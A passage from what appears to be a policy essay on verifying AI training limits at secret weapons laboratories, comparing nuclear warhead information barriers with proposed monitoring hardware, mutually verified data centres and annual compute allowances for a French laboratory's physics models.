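A laboratory could at least keep its own encrypted records and give inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors would learn nothing about the warhead from the hashes. If they later had grounds to suspect a particular week, they could check whether the laboratory had changed that week's records since giving them the hashes, but not whether it had falsified the records from the start.

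### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads. A detector can confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but its full readings also give clues to the design. An information barrier takes the readings, compares them with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only whether they pass, usually with a green or red light.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on ways for inspectors to check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a secret shape. The instruments would show whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, without displaying the measurements.

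The Sarov weapons institute built one of these instruments, called AVNG, with American help. It demonstrated AVNG to Russian and American specialists in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. When measuring unclassified material in open mode, AVNG displayed all its data so observers could check that it worked. In secure mode, it showed only the lights. Russian weapons scientists have therefore built a device to give foreigners a yes-or-no answer about secret objects. But the governments' willingness to use such devices had lagged behind the technology, and the Trilateral Initiative had ended seven years before the demonstration without any plutonium coming under inspection.

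Britain and Norway also needed an information barrier for their practice inspections. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without them worked together on checking warhead dismantlement. They jointly designed the barrier as a simple, battery-powered device with a gamma-ray detector and electronics that both sides could examine. In the 2009 exercise, it only had to recognise the radioactive cobalt that stood in for plutonium. The two countries held a third exercise in Britain in December 2010 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

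The prototypes showed that a barrier could give the right answer while hiding the readings, but it was harder to give both sides confidence in the device. Inspectors had to worry that the host had rigged the device to show green, and the host had to worry that it was secretly storing data. Designing it together helps, as does building several copies and letting inspectors choose some to take apart. But the American and British governments found in an exercise in 2010 and 2011 that participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that by 2015 Britain and Norway were studying confidence in verification as a subject in its own right.

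Inspectors can also check a warhead by comparing its readings with those from a warhead known to be real. They must first be able to trust that reference, because if the laboratory supplies a false one, every later comparison will be wrong. Kimpson's recordings of permitted work have the same weakness.

### A barrier for a computer

An information barrier for EXA1-HE could combine power probes with counts of network traffic. A sealed box at the site would analyse the readings, delete them and report once a month whether it had found large-scale training. Inspectors could read the result under the laboratory's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with some of their instruments. Baker and colleagues suggest also letting the owner check a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

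Checking a secret computer for AI training would be harder than checking a warhead. An information barrier for warheads usually has to confirm that something is present, and a host can't easily fake weapons plutonium. A barrier for computers would have to confirm that thousands of chips had not been used for training over many months, while the host might be trying to disguise it. It would also report repeatedly, and Daley warns that a series of apparently harmless reports can reveal patterns, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images or purchasing records. Monthly reports would reveal less than reports every few seconds, but inspectors might learn of a training run only after it had finished.

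If the detector showed a red light, the laboratory might say that a new simulation had confused it, and would have to prove this without showing anyone the code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre that could help. Rival governments would check its hardware and software together, and it would analyse secret material without revealing it to any of them. The report proposes combining it with special monitoring hardware in the data centres under inspection. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals on the assumption that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover that work. They conclude that governments can't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

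In principle, France could send a disputed code to this data centre, where an agreed program would examine it and report only whether it trained an AI model. France would have to trust that China, Russia and the United States, which had all helped to check the building, had left no way to copy the code out of it. A weapons laboratory is very unlikely to take that risk soon. France might be more willing to send the power and traffic records, which would do much less damage if they leaked. A small trusted computer at the laboratory could also analyse these records, so they would never have to leave the site.

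### An AI model of weapons physics

Suppose the French laboratory trains a neural network to replace the slowest part of a weapons code, the part that calculates how radiation moves through hot plasma. The network has a billion parameters, and its training data is two trillion numbers from earlier simulations. At six operations per parameter for each number, training takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or about three hours on EXA1-HE. The laboratory has plenty of data, since a single instant of a billion-cell radiation calculation contains five times as many numbers as the training needs.

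The network could not write a sentence or computer code, and it would be useless outside a narrow branch of physics. Article VIII of the draft agreement leaves research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. But the network counts as AI under the draft, and its training exceeds 10^22 operations, so the laboratory would have to show inspectors data describing the inside of an exploding warhead.

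The laboratory could make the network slightly smaller to stay below the threshold, or ask for an exception, which the draft allows for safe activities. If it got an exception, inspectors would still have to confirm that it was training a physics model and not something else. A power probe would detect training, but Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier does not tell one kind of model from another. A program in a mutually verified data centre could check whether the training data looked like physics or text. However, a determined laboratory could disguise text as numbers, and inspectors could not look at the data to settle a doubtful case.

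An annual allowance would be easier to check because the information barrier would not have to identify what a laboratory had trained. The agreement might let each weapons laboratory perform up to 10^23 training operations a year without showing anyone its code or data. That is enough to train eight networks of this size, and EXA1-HE could do it in 26 hours. The barrier would add up the time the chips spent on training and report only whether the total exceeded the allowance.

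The laboratory could misuse the allowance to train a small language model with about a third of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-3. It could also fine-tune a much stronger open-weight model, though the draft already permits further training of up to 10^23 operations with approval. The risk is fairly small with current methods, and probably worth accepting if it persuades a nuclear-armed state to let monitors in. As training methods improved, the allowance would have to shrink, and laboratories that relied on neural networks in their weapons codes would resist every cut.
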